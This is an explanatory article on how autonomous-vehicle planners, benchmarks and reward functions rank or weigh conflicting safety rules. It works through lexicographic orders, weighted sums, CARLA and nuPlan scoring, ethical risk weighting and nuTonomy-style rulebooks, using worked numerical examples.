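# Ranking and weighing conflicting safety requirements for autonomous vehicles

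## Why safety requirements conflict, and what kinds of ranking there are

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck driven by software. One part of that software, the planner, repeatedly compares possible courses for the next few seconds and picks one. Its designers want the car to hit nobody, obey traffic law, stay in its lane, keep its distance, reach its destination and ride smoothly. Usually some course meets all these requirements well enough, but sometimes none does, and the planner has to relax at least one. Specialists don't generally agree on how to rank the requirements, or even on what form a ranking should take.

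In the formal literature, a *rule* is any requirement or objective against which a drive can be scored, including comfort as well as collision avoidance. A *trajectory* is one possible course of the vehicle, judged together with what the other road users do. Each trajectory has a *violation score* for each rule, which is zero if the trajectory fully complies and higher the more badly it breaks the rule.

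### Three conflicts on the road

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software against ranked rules, starts from two real drives. In the first, a scooter rider in a bike lane in Austin fell onto the road in front of a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The car could not both miss the rider and keep its lane, so it swerved left into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, posted the footage as an example of the system's safety benefits (FOX 7 Austin, *Caught on video*), and few people would disagree with him. But the same manoeuvre can end badly. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a Tesla in Romania that collided with an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto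 the road.

The second drive, in which a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to get around a large puddle, is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues interpret this as putting comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road, but whether that is right depends on the puddle. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* describes a car that stopped because of water, so other drivers had to steer around it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. Water on the road can affect comfort, progress or safety, and a designer has to decide which is at stake before any ranking can help.

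The third conflict is between obeying the law and driving as other people do. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. An autonomous car can keep to the limit or match the traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of a crash. Waymo faced this choice when it began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) reported that Waymo's cars would obey the limit except in rare situations, and so might travel well below the speed of the traffic around them. InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* relays that the exception was "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances". This policy in effect ranks safety first, the speed limit second and keeping up with traffic third.

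Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides in all markets in November 2026, after California banned its driverless cars from state freeways. The state's motor vehicle department cited repeated incursions into construction zones, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. An earlier recall, in June, concerned software that failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. A better ranking of requirements would not have fixed a fault like that, because priorities only matter once the car has recognized what is in front of it.

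These cases differ from the well-known philosophical puzzle in which a car must choose whom to kill. A philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford came to think that ordinary crosswalks, turns and intersections raise harder and broader questions than that puzzle does (World Economic Forum, 2018).

### Why the designer cannot decline to rank

Suppose a planner must choose between two trajectories, one that breaks only the lane rule and one that breaks only the comfort rule. If it chooses the first, it has put comfort above lane keeping, at least for those violation scores in that situation. This is true whether an engineer wrote the priority down, a numerical weight implies it, or a neural network learned it from examples. Stopping doesn't avoid the choice, because standing still is also a trajectory with its own scores. The stalled Waymo in Austin, for example, held up the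 drivers behind it.

The argument is slightly weaker than it may sound, because a single choice shows which rule takes priority only at the magnitudes involved. A car that crosses the line to avoid a deep puddle may stay in its lane for a shallow one. A planner's choices across many situations also don't have to fit any single ranking of the rules. An unwritten ranking may be a set of separate decisions, some of which contradict others.

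Tesla has argued for leaving the ranking unwritten. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who heads Tesla's AI team, gave the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. He said this trade-off is "hard to write in explicit code", yet anyone who looks at the scene can see that the view is clear and the oncoming lane is empty. Tesla's cars run on a single network that takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as calling such moments "mini-trolley problems" and claiming that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value.

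Elluswamy is right that the trade-off is hard to write down, but copying drivers may not yield the right priorities. In a ten-day study of city streets in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo (2023) observed vehicles exceeding the speed limit up to 47% of the time, and a network that imitates drivers will also speed unless engineers filter that behavior out. An unwritten ranking is also hard for an outsider to check. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* notes that US regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 into possible traffic violations by Tesla's driving software, including driving in the wrong lane. Without a stated priority, it can be hard to tell from video whether a car entered the oncoming lane by mistake or to make a sensible detour. Elluswamy replies that engineers can ask the network, in plain language, why it did something,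 but the answer is another output of the same network, and nobody can inspect it before the drive.

Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports that Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says Waymo, like Tesla, has moved from rules written by engineers towards learning from examples. Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that federal standards should push in the opposite direction by requiring manufacturers to identify the conditions in which ordinary driving rules conflict with, for example, a police officer's hand signals, and to demonstrate what the car does in each.

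### Kinds of ranking, in one example

A car comes upon a fallen rider. It has three trajectories open to it, and three rules score them. The numbers are illustrative.

| Trajectory | Collision (impact speed, m/s) | Lane keeping (metres over the line) | Comfort (braking beyond 3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Firm braking | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard braking | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The notation x ≼ y means "x is at least as good as y". The relation ≼ is a *preorder* if it is reflexive (x ≼ x for every x) and transitive (x ≼ y and y ≼ z together give x ≼ z). If x ≼ y holds but y ≼ x does not, x is strictly better than y. If both hold, x and y are *equal*, or tied. If neither holds, they are *incomparable*.

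The other kinds of ranking are preorders with added restrictions. A *partial order* has no ties between different items, but some pairs may go uncompared. In a *weak order*, every pair is compared, but there may be ties. In a *total order*, every pair is compared and there are no ties, so the items form a list from best to worst. Three items allow 29 different preorders, of which 19 are partial orders, 13 are weak orders and 6 are total orders. The 6 total orders are also counted among the partial orders and the weak orders.

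The trajectories in the table can be ranked in each of these ways, depending on what the designer specifies about the rules. A designer might rank all three rules, with collision first, then lane keeping, then comfort. A *lexicographic comparison* applies the most important rule first and uses the next only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. All three trajectories score 0 on collision. The swerve does worse on lane keeping, so it comes last. Comfort then separates the other two, and the total order is firm braking, hard braking, swerve. If the designer puts comfort above lane keeping, the swerve moves from last to first, followed by firm braking and then hard braking.

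Under lexicographic comparison, even a slight loss on a higher-ranked requirement outweighs any gain on lower-ranked ones. Suppose the road is wet and firm braking ends with the car touching the rider at 0.1 m/s. Firm braking now comes last under either order, however much better it is for lane keeping or comfort.

A weak order appears if the designer drops comfort from the comparison altogether. Firm and hard braking tie, and both beat the swerve.

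Suppose a designer is sure that the collision rule outranks the other two but has no settled view on lane keeping against comfort. Firm braking still beats hard braking, since it does better on comfort and no worse on anything else. The swerve cannot be ranked against either, because the designer has not decided whether going one metre over the line is worse than the extra braking. The result is a partial order. If the comfort rule records only whether braking exceeds 3 m/s², firm and hard braking tie, while the swerve stays incomparable with both. The result is then a preorder that is neither a partial order nor a weak order. Rulebooks, which put a preorder on the rules, can leave such pairs unranked, whereas consistent evaluators turn a partial order on yes-or-no requirements into a weak order on sets of them.

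### Equal is not the same as incomparable

A tie and an incomparable pair have different consequences, although both leave the planner without a winner.

Suppose the designer judges the swerve and hard braking to be equal. Since firm braking is strictly better than hard braking, it must also be strictly better than the swerve. From firm ≼ hard and hard ≼ swerve, transitivity gives firm ≼ swerve. If swerve ≼ firm also held, then combining it with hard ≼ swerve would give hard ≼ firm, which is false. So by comparing the swerve with hard braking, the designer has also ranked the swerve against firm braking, perhaps without having considered that pair.

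If the swerve and hard braking are instead incomparable, softening the braking from hard (4) to firm (2) is a clear improvement, but it may still not make braking better than the swerve. An engineer can therefore test whether two options are equal or incomparable by slightly improving one of them. If they were equal, the improved option will now be better than the other, but it may not be if they were incomparable.

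The same is true of rules. Wongpiromsarn gives staying within the drivable area and respecting lane direction as an example of two rules with equal rank, and the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an incomparable pair. If two rules have equal rank, any rule a designer places above one is also above the other. This does not follow if the two rules are incomparable. Wongpiromsarn also matches weighted sums to rules of equal importance, and lexicographic comparison to a total order of priority. Neither method can leave two rules uncompared, so a designer who is undecided but marks them "equal" has still committed to a ranking.

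### Three sources of difficulty

Chang and colleagues formalize 19 rules and measure violations in different units. They score a collision by kinetic energy, lack of clearance by metres, speeding by the square of the excess speed, and driving on the wrong side by the area of the car on that side, summed over time. There is no physical conversion rate between square metres of wrong lane and joules. The choice of measure matters even within one rule. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre, instead of its whole outline, was on the correct side, their ranking produced a different preference in 69 of the comparisons they ran.

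*Disagreement about priorities.* Two people can accept every number in the table and still rank the trajectories in opposite ways, because one puts lane keeping above comfort and the other does not. Reporting the scores in a common unit would not resolve this. There are about 10¹⁷ total orders of 19 rules, and Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders at more than 10³⁵ if some pairs can be left uncompared. In the set of human driving judgements they used, the median agreement between an individual annotator and the aggregate preference was about 84%. Some apparent disagreement is only a change of context (for an ambulance on duty, progress may reasonably rank above staying on its own side of the road), but people also differ over the same scene.

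*Uncertain outcomes.* The table assumes that the brakes work as expected and that the rider stays where he fell. A planner can't be sure of either. Sensors miss objects and report ones that don't exist, as an essay on the robotics site Robohub points out, and nobody can be sure what another driver will do next. The car's own behaviour can also change the odds. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car doing 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a sidewalk. If it slows gently, some of them may take this as an invitation to cross, and the chance that someone steps out rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Any collision would be milder, with a violation score (the square of the impact speed) of 175 instead of 225. Slowing down therefore improves the worst case but raises the average score from 0.225 to 1.75. Even if one person measured every violation in the same unit and had a fixed list of priorities, that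 person would still have to decide whether the worst case or the average counts.

Uncertainty also partly explains why the rules conflict. Staying out of the oncoming lane matters mostly because there might be oncoming traffic, as there was in the Romanian crash. Elluswamy's defence of the puddle detour is in effect that the camera had shown that the lane was clear, so most of the reason for the rule no longer applied.

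## Weighted scores: adding all the requirements into one number

A common way to settle conflicts between rules is to give each rule a weight, multiply each violation score by its weight, and add up the results. The planner then picks the trajectory with the lowest total. If a trajectory x has violation scores v₁(x) to vₙ(x), its total is

J(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive numbers that the designer chooses.

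In the fallen rider example, if each metre over the line adds 3 points and each m/s² of braking beyond the comfort limit adds 1, the swerve totals 3, firm braking 2 and hard braking 4, so the car brakes firmly. On the wet road, firm braking ends with the car touching the rider at 0.1 m/s, so the total for firm braking rises to 2 + 0.1w, where w is the weight on impact speed. The car still brakes firmly if w is below 10, but swerves if w is above 10.

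The ratio of two weights sets how much of one violation the planner will accept to avoid a given amount of another. In this example, a metre over the line counts as much as 3 m/s² of extra braking, and a collision weight of 10 would make 1 m/s of impact speed count as much as about 3.3 metres over the line. The planner will make these trade-offs even if the designer never considered them.

In reinforcement learning, where software learns to drive by trial and error, the total has its sign reversed and becomes a reward to maximize. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they examined add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no explicit priority among them. The units and size of each term then determine, more or less by accident, how much of one goal makes up for a loss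 in another.

### Benchmarks that multiply as well as add

Benchmarks for driving software now often combine some rules in a weighted average and multiply it by the scores for the others, so that a serious failure can override the rest. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), one failed multiplier brings the score to zero, whereas the added terms allow compromise, for example between comfort and progress. These scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, unlike with violation scores.

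*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scoring for nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. *FlowR2A* (2026) gives the weights for both versions of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores predicted trajectories.

| Benchmark | Rules that multiply | Rules in the average, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | No at-fault collision, drivable area, making progress, driving direction | Time to collision 5, progress 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
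| NAVSIM v1 | No at-fault collision, drivable area | Time to collision 5, progress 5, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM v2 | As v1, plus driving direction and traffic lights | Time to collision 5, progress 5, lane keeping 2, two comfort measures 2 each |

Time to collision is how long the car and another object would take to hit each other if both kept their speed and heading. NAVSIM has no term for the speed limit, which carries a quarter of the weight in nuPlan's average.

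To see how nuPlan's formula behaves, suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane. In the first drive, the car goes straight around it, spends 5 metres in the oncoming lane, and does everything else perfectly. In the second, it brakes hard enough to fail the comfort check, waits for the van to move, and covers only 40% of the distance that a human driver covered in the same scene. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), nuPlan's driving-direction score is 0.5 for between 2 and 6 metres in oncoming traffic and 0 beyond that. The two drives therefore score:

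- Detour: 0.5 × (5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 16 = 0.50
- Waiting: 1 × (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.4 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.69

Waiting therefore scores higher. But a van is five or six metres long, so a real detour would probably need more than 6 metres of the oncoming lane, which scores 0. The waiting car also scores 0 if it covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance, because it then fails the "making progress" multiplier. If the van never moves, both drives score 0 and rank as equal. Two unavoidable at-fault collisions that both set the multiplier to zero also rank as equal, however different their impact speeds.

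Benchmark designers have worked around this problem in two ways. The interPlan benchmark, introduced in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), switches off the driving-direction penalty in scenes where the car has to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. NAVSIM v2 gives the software full marks for any rule on which the recorded human driver scored 0 in the same scene, as *PlanWAM* (2026) explains. This is a simple way to allow for exceptions, but it also excuses the software from rules that the human driver broke by mistake.

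The leaderboard of CARLA, an open driving simulator, uses a different mixture. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor,

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j. The coefficient cⱼ is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. In the previous version, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for a pedestrian or 0.7 for a red light.

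CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because participants had found they could score higher by ending a drive early than by trying to finish it. Suppose a car runs six red lights, evenly spaced along the route. Under the old formula, it scores 100 × 0.7⁶ = 11.8 for finishing and 50 × 0.7³ = 17.2 for stopping halfway. Under the new one, it scores 100 / 3.4 = 29.4 for finishing and 50 / 2.2 = 22.7 for stopping halfway. The change removes the advantage of stopping early when infractions come at a steady rate, but not when most of them come late in the route. A car with no infractions in the first half still scores 50 if it stops there, but only 29.4 if it finishes and runs six red lights in the second half.

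### What the weights accept in exchange for a crash

These formulas imply some surprising trade-offs. In nuPlan's average, failing the comfort check lowers the total as much as losing 40% of the progress score. On the CARLA leaderboard, a car that finishes its route after hitting one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route perfectly and stops. Hitting two pedestrians lowers the score as much as running five red lights. Under the old formula, it was equivalent to running about four, so the revision, which was meant to discourage early stopping, also reduced the penalty for running red lights relative to the penalty for hitting pedestrians.

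A leaderboard's designers can accept such rates if they only want to compare research software. In a reward function they matter more, because the software learns to exploit them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how much risk published rewards accept. They compared three drives: one where the car stays parked, one where it reaches its destination, and one where it drives well until it crashes halfway. People would presumably rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. If a reward function agrees, there is some probability of success, p, at which it is indifferent between staying parked and attempting the trip:

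G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive. At that point the car completes p / (1 − p) trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. Multiplying by the length of a trip gives a distance per collision.

One of the rewards, for crossing intersections, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that passed. Knox and colleagues estimated that a crossing covers 20 metres and takes 4 seconds, so a success totals 0.8 and a crash −10.1. A car that sits still until time runs out gets −1. Driving and sitting still have the same average score when 83.5% of crossings succeed, or about five successful crossings per crash. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car goes more than about 0.11 km between collisions.

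That was one of the better results. Of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could do the calculation, seven gave even a certain crash a higher total than staying parked. Under the strictest, driving broke even with staying parked at one collision per 1.02 km. They estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

The original CARLA reward from 2017, for example, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which Knox and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1. A total wreck therefore cancelled out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. A crash also ended the drive, so the car lost any points it could have gained afterwards. But a car that crashed after 500 metres still scored about 501, compared with 0 for one that never set off.

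The exact distances depend on guesses about speed and trip length, but the gap is far too large for different guesses to close it. Knox and colleagues point out that one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. The rewards come from research papers and don't show what robotaxi companies use.

Designers may want a small collision penalty because software that is just starting to learn crashes so often that a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In practice, designers seem to have picked numbers that made training work. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the software drove acceptably.

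Abouelazm and colleagues looked for later methods of validating driving rewards and found no comprehensive one apart from Knox's manual checks. More recent rewards don't look obviously stricter. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for reaching the destination and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those two numbers alone, three arrivals cancel out five collisions. The method also controls risk separately, so a car trained with it won't necessarily trade collisions for arrivals. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) sets the reward for a 3.2-second stretch of driving to −5 if the car has a collision at any impact speed or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area.

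Researchers can also infer the weights from a controller's behaviour. *Ethics2vec* (2025) takes ten control laws, some more aggressive than others, and derives the relative weight each one gives to the risk of an accident and the risk of arriving late. A careful controller allows a small increase in accident risk only for a very large reduction in lateness. This method doesn't need access to the reward function, so it could be useful for software that learned its priorities from examples.

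Changing the weights can also reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) found that rewarding only progress led to high accident rates, and that adding a risk term reduced collisions. In dense traffic, however, the car left the road slightly more often with the paper's best reward, in 12.8% of drives.

Knox and colleagues suggest stating every term in money, so that anyone can see how much each term counts against the others and object if they disagree. The US Department of Transportation already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which prices a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60.

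### Compromises that no weights will choose

A designer might be unable to get the behaviour they want with any set of weights. A trajectory is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative is at least as good on every rule and strictly better on at least one. With positive weights, the trajectory with the lowest total is always Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal trajectories don't have the lowest total under any weights.

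Suppose a parked truck sticks out into the lane, and the car has three options.

| Option | Distance over the line (m) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 |
| Creep past | 0.6 | 6 |
| Swing out | 1 | 0 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. Let a be the weight per metre over the line and b the weight per second of delay. Creeping past totals 0.6a + 6b and waiting totals 10b, so creeping past is better than waiting only if a is less than about 6.7b. Swinging out totals a, so creeping past is better than swinging out only if a is more than 15b. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, so the car will always either wait or swing out, even if the designer thinks creeping past is the sensible compromise.

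On a graph of the two scores, creeping past lies above the straight line between the other two options. This can't happen if the set of achievable scores is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. In that case, every Pareto-optimal option has the lowest total for some choice of weights, though some weights may have to be zero. Driving often produces non-convex sets because some choices have no workable midpoint. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the trajectory halfway between hits it.

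It's debatable how much of a defect this is. If the car chose between waiting and swinging out by coin toss, it would average 0.5 metres over the line and 5 seconds of delay, which is better on both rules than creeping past. For a fleet that meets thousands of parked trucks, the average may be what matters. But an oncoming driver meets only one car, and may care more that it doesn't go a full metre over the line.

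Designers can also reach the compromise by squaring both violation scores, so that the last half metre over the line adds more to the total than the first. Creeping past then scores 0.36a + 36b, waiting scores 100b, and swinging out scores a. Creeping past is the best option whenever a is between about 56 and 178 times b.

### A weight has no meaning without its scale

Squaring the scores changed which option could win, and even a change of units can alter a ranking. If a designer measures how far the car is over the line in centimetres instead of metres and keeps the old weight, lane keeping counts for a hundred times as much as before.

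A requirement's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. In nuPlan, progress has a weight of 5 and comfort a weight of 2. Suppose the planners in a competition all score between 0.95 and 1 on progress, while some pass the comfort check and others fail it. Before averaging, two planners can then differ by at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 points on progress but by 2 points on comfort, so comfort will mostly decide the winner despite its smaller weight.

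*Swing weighting* sets weights by asking a designer to compare improvements over stated ranges. The designer imagines a drive at the worst end of the range for every rule and picks the rule they would most like to move to the best end. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. For the parked truck, a designer might give 100 points to going from 1 metre over the line to none, and 40 points to cutting the delay from 10 seconds to none. The weights are then 100 per metre and 4 per second, and the totals are 40 for waiting, 84 for creeping past and 100 for swinging out. If the delay could be as long as a minute, the designer would have to rate the swings again, because the delay swing would be larger.

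In the *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people instead judge how many times more important one rule is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose someone says that safe distance is twice as important as progress, progress three times as important as comfort, and safe distance four times as important as comfort. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the first two imply that safe distance is six times as important as comfort. The method finds the weights that fit all the answers as well as possible, here about 0.56 for safe distance, 0.32 for progress and 0.12 for comfort. It also measures how inconsistent the answers are, which makes it good at catching contradictions. But the question "how much more important is safety than comfort?" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the amounts of safety and comfort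 being compared.

In its original form, the method also scores each option relative to the others, so the scores under each rule add up to 1. Adding an option changes all of them, and can even reverse the order of two options that haven't changed. This is known as *rank reversal*. (Arrow's theorem, about combining people's rankings, includes a related condition.)

Something similar can happen in the driving benchmark NAVSIM v1. *PlanWAM* notes that the benchmark normalizes progress within the set of proposed trajectories. Suppose it divides each distance by the longest one in the set, and that none of the following drives involves a collision or leaves the drivable area.

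| Drive | Distance (m) | Time to collision | Comfort | Score without the reckless drive | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gentle | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reckless | 40 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.42 |

The brisk drive scores higher than the gentle one, but adding the reckless drive to the set reverses their order. The reckless drive ranks last, but including it lowers the other two drives' progress scores, so comfort counts for relatively more. Measuring progress against a fixed reference point, such as the recorded human driver's progress in nuPlan, prevents this.

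Different methods can also rank the same data differently. The two CARLA formulas differ on whether the car that runs red lights should finish its route. For the parked truck, suppose a metre over the line counts as much as 10 seconds of delay. Adding the weighted violations ranks creeping past the truck last, with 12 points against 10 for each of the other options. Comparing only each option's largest weighted violation ranks it first, with 6 points against 10. The scores and weights are the same in both cases, so choosing the method is a decision about priorities.

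As a precaution, researchers can check whether a result holds when the weights change. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for unusual driving situations, lists five sets of weights, with the weight on progress ranging from 0.20 to 0.50. Researchers can also learn the weights from recordings of expert drivers, but Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computing power and varied data, and that the best weights may change with the context or manoeuvre.

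### Putting weights on moral principles

The rules so far measure things like distance and delay. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, weight ethical principles instead. Their planner generates many trajectories and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, but deliberately not on age or gender.

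The planner first sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and returns to them only if it has no valid alternative. It then ranks the valid trajectories by a total cost for risk, comfort and mobility. If none is valid, it drops comfort and mobility and considers risk alone. The risk cost combines four principles:

- The *Bayes principle* minimizes the average risk across all road users.
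- The *equality principle* minimizes the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The *maximin principle* minimizes the greatest possible harm to anyone, regardless of its probability.
- The *responsibility principle* partly discounts risks to people who caused them, for example by breaking a traffic rule. It never discounts them completely.

The weights determine how much extra risk the planner accepts for a fairer distribution. Suppose one trajectory puts a risk of 0.001 on the car's occupants and 0.013 on a cyclist, and another puts 0.009 on each. The first has the lower average risk (0.007 against 0.009), but its two risks differ by 0.012. If the Bayes and equality principles have equal weight, and both trajectories score the same on the other principles, the first costs 0.019 and the second 0.009. The planner therefore picks the second, with a 29% higher average risk.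 It would pick the first only if equality had less than a sixth of the weight of the Bayes principle.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The planner produced similar high-end risks for the car to a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk, and clearly lower high-end risks for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

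Even with equal weights, the maximin term can dominate the total. It contains only the harm, while the Bayes and equality terms also contain collision probabilities, which are usually tiny. A possible harm of 0.5 would far outweigh the values of 0.019 and 0.009 in the example above. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore raise the harm to a power of at least 1. At a power of 7, 0.5 shrinks to about 0.008. The choice of power matters as much as the choice of weight and is much harder to explain to the public. The researchers don't propose final values for the weights or the maximum risk, and say these should come from a social consensus among road users.

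*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* later applied the planner's approach to software that learns by trial and error. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate risk only from the autonomous vehicle's perspective, though both parts of the risk can differ between road users' perspectives. Its planner balances the risk from everyone's perspective against the car's travel efficiency. In large-scale simulations, this reduced the overall risk and changed how it was distributed. The planner still needs a set rate for trading risk against efficiency.

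### The case for weights

Weighted scores remain popular for good reasons. Any two totals are equal, or one is lower, so the scores produce a weak order, and a planner that has to choose within a fraction of a second can always compare two trajectories. A reinforcement learner also normally needs a single number to maximize.

Weights also allow a small sacrifice on an important rule for a large gain elsewhere, which strict lexicographic comparison forbids. Few people would want a car to brake violently on an empty road to avoid crossing the line by a centimetre. A designer who wants something close to a strict priority can often get it by setting a large enough weight. Lexicographic methods also have numbers to set. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss a learning method that ranks four goals strictly, and note that each goal needs a hand-tuned threshold.

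Much of the evidence against weighted scores is evidence only against particular weights. The original CARLA reward treated a wreck as equivalent to a fraction of a millimetre of progress, but its designers could have chosen other weights, and a check like Knox's would have caught the error. The non-convexity problem is more basic, but different violation scores can sometimes avoid it.

Even with better numbers, the formula needs an exchange rate for every pair of rules, including pairs on which the designer has no opinion. A designer may be sure that avoiding a collision matters more than lane keeping, but be unable to say how many seconds of delay a metre over the line is worth. They still have to enter a number, and the planner will use it just as it uses the others.

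## Rulebooks: scoring each rule and ranking only what is agreed

A *rulebook* lets the designer leave that number out. The designer scores each rule separately, states which rules take priority over others, and leaves two rules unranked if nobody has settled their priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. Their 2019 paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describes the method and reports that the company's cars used it.

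### Scoring a violation

Each rule first needs a violation score, and the choice of score can decide which trajectory is chosen before anyone ranks the rules. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the simplest score is 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 if it doesn't. Censi and colleagues consider this of little use in practice, because a car may have to break the limit for a more important reason. Once it has, slowing down again doesn't improve the score, since 46 km/h for a second and 90 km/h for a minute both score 1. They suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. Chang and colleagues use the squared excess, which ignores how long the car was speeding.

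| Drive | Yes/no | Seconds over the limit | Seconds × largest excess | Largest excess squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 km/h for 3 seconds | 1 | 3 | 60 | 400 |
| 50 km/h for 10 seconds | 1 | 10 | 50 | 25 |

The two drives tie on the yes/no score. The drive with the short burst does better on the score that counts only time, and the drive with the long, slight excess does better on the other two.

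A bare ban on collisions has the same weakness as the yes/no speed rule, since it gives no guidance once a collision is unavoidable. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. Because kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, a car that knocks a 75 kg person up to its own speed transfers about 3,750 joules at 10 m/s but only about 940 at 5 m/s. This score therefore strongly favors braking even when it is too late to stop.

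This score also contains an ethical judgement, because two designers who rank the rules identically can score them differently and so build cars that make different choices. Suppose the car must hit either one person at 8 m/s or two people at 5 m/s each, and the planner adds up the scores for everyone it hits. If the score is energy, hitting the two people totals 1,875 joules and hitting the one totals 2,400, so the car hits the two. If the score is impact speed, the totals are 10 m/s and 8 m/s, so the car hits the one.

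Chang and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They score clearance from other vehicles by the largest shortfall at any moment of the drive, and in an alternative version by the sum of the shortfalls over the whole drive. Suppose the car should keep 1 metre away and the planner checks the distance at regular intervals. One trajectory comes within 0.4 metres of a van at a single check. Another stays 0.8 metres from a row of parked cars for five checks. The second trajectory is better by largest shortfall (0.2 metres against 0.6), but the first is better by sum (0.6 against 1.0).

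When Chang and colleagues scored each rule by the sum of shortfalls instead of the largest one, six of their rulebook's preferences changed. Sorting nearby vehicles into front, left and right by a different method changed only 23 preferences, but in 251 comparisons a different rule decided the outcome. The rulebook mostly ranked trajectories the same way, but often for a different reason, which matters if investigators want to use it to explain why a car did something.

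A good score also keeps rising as the violation gets worse. Chang and colleagues score leaving the road partly by the area of the car that is outside it, but that area stops growing once the whole car has left. They therefore add the square of the car's distance from the road.

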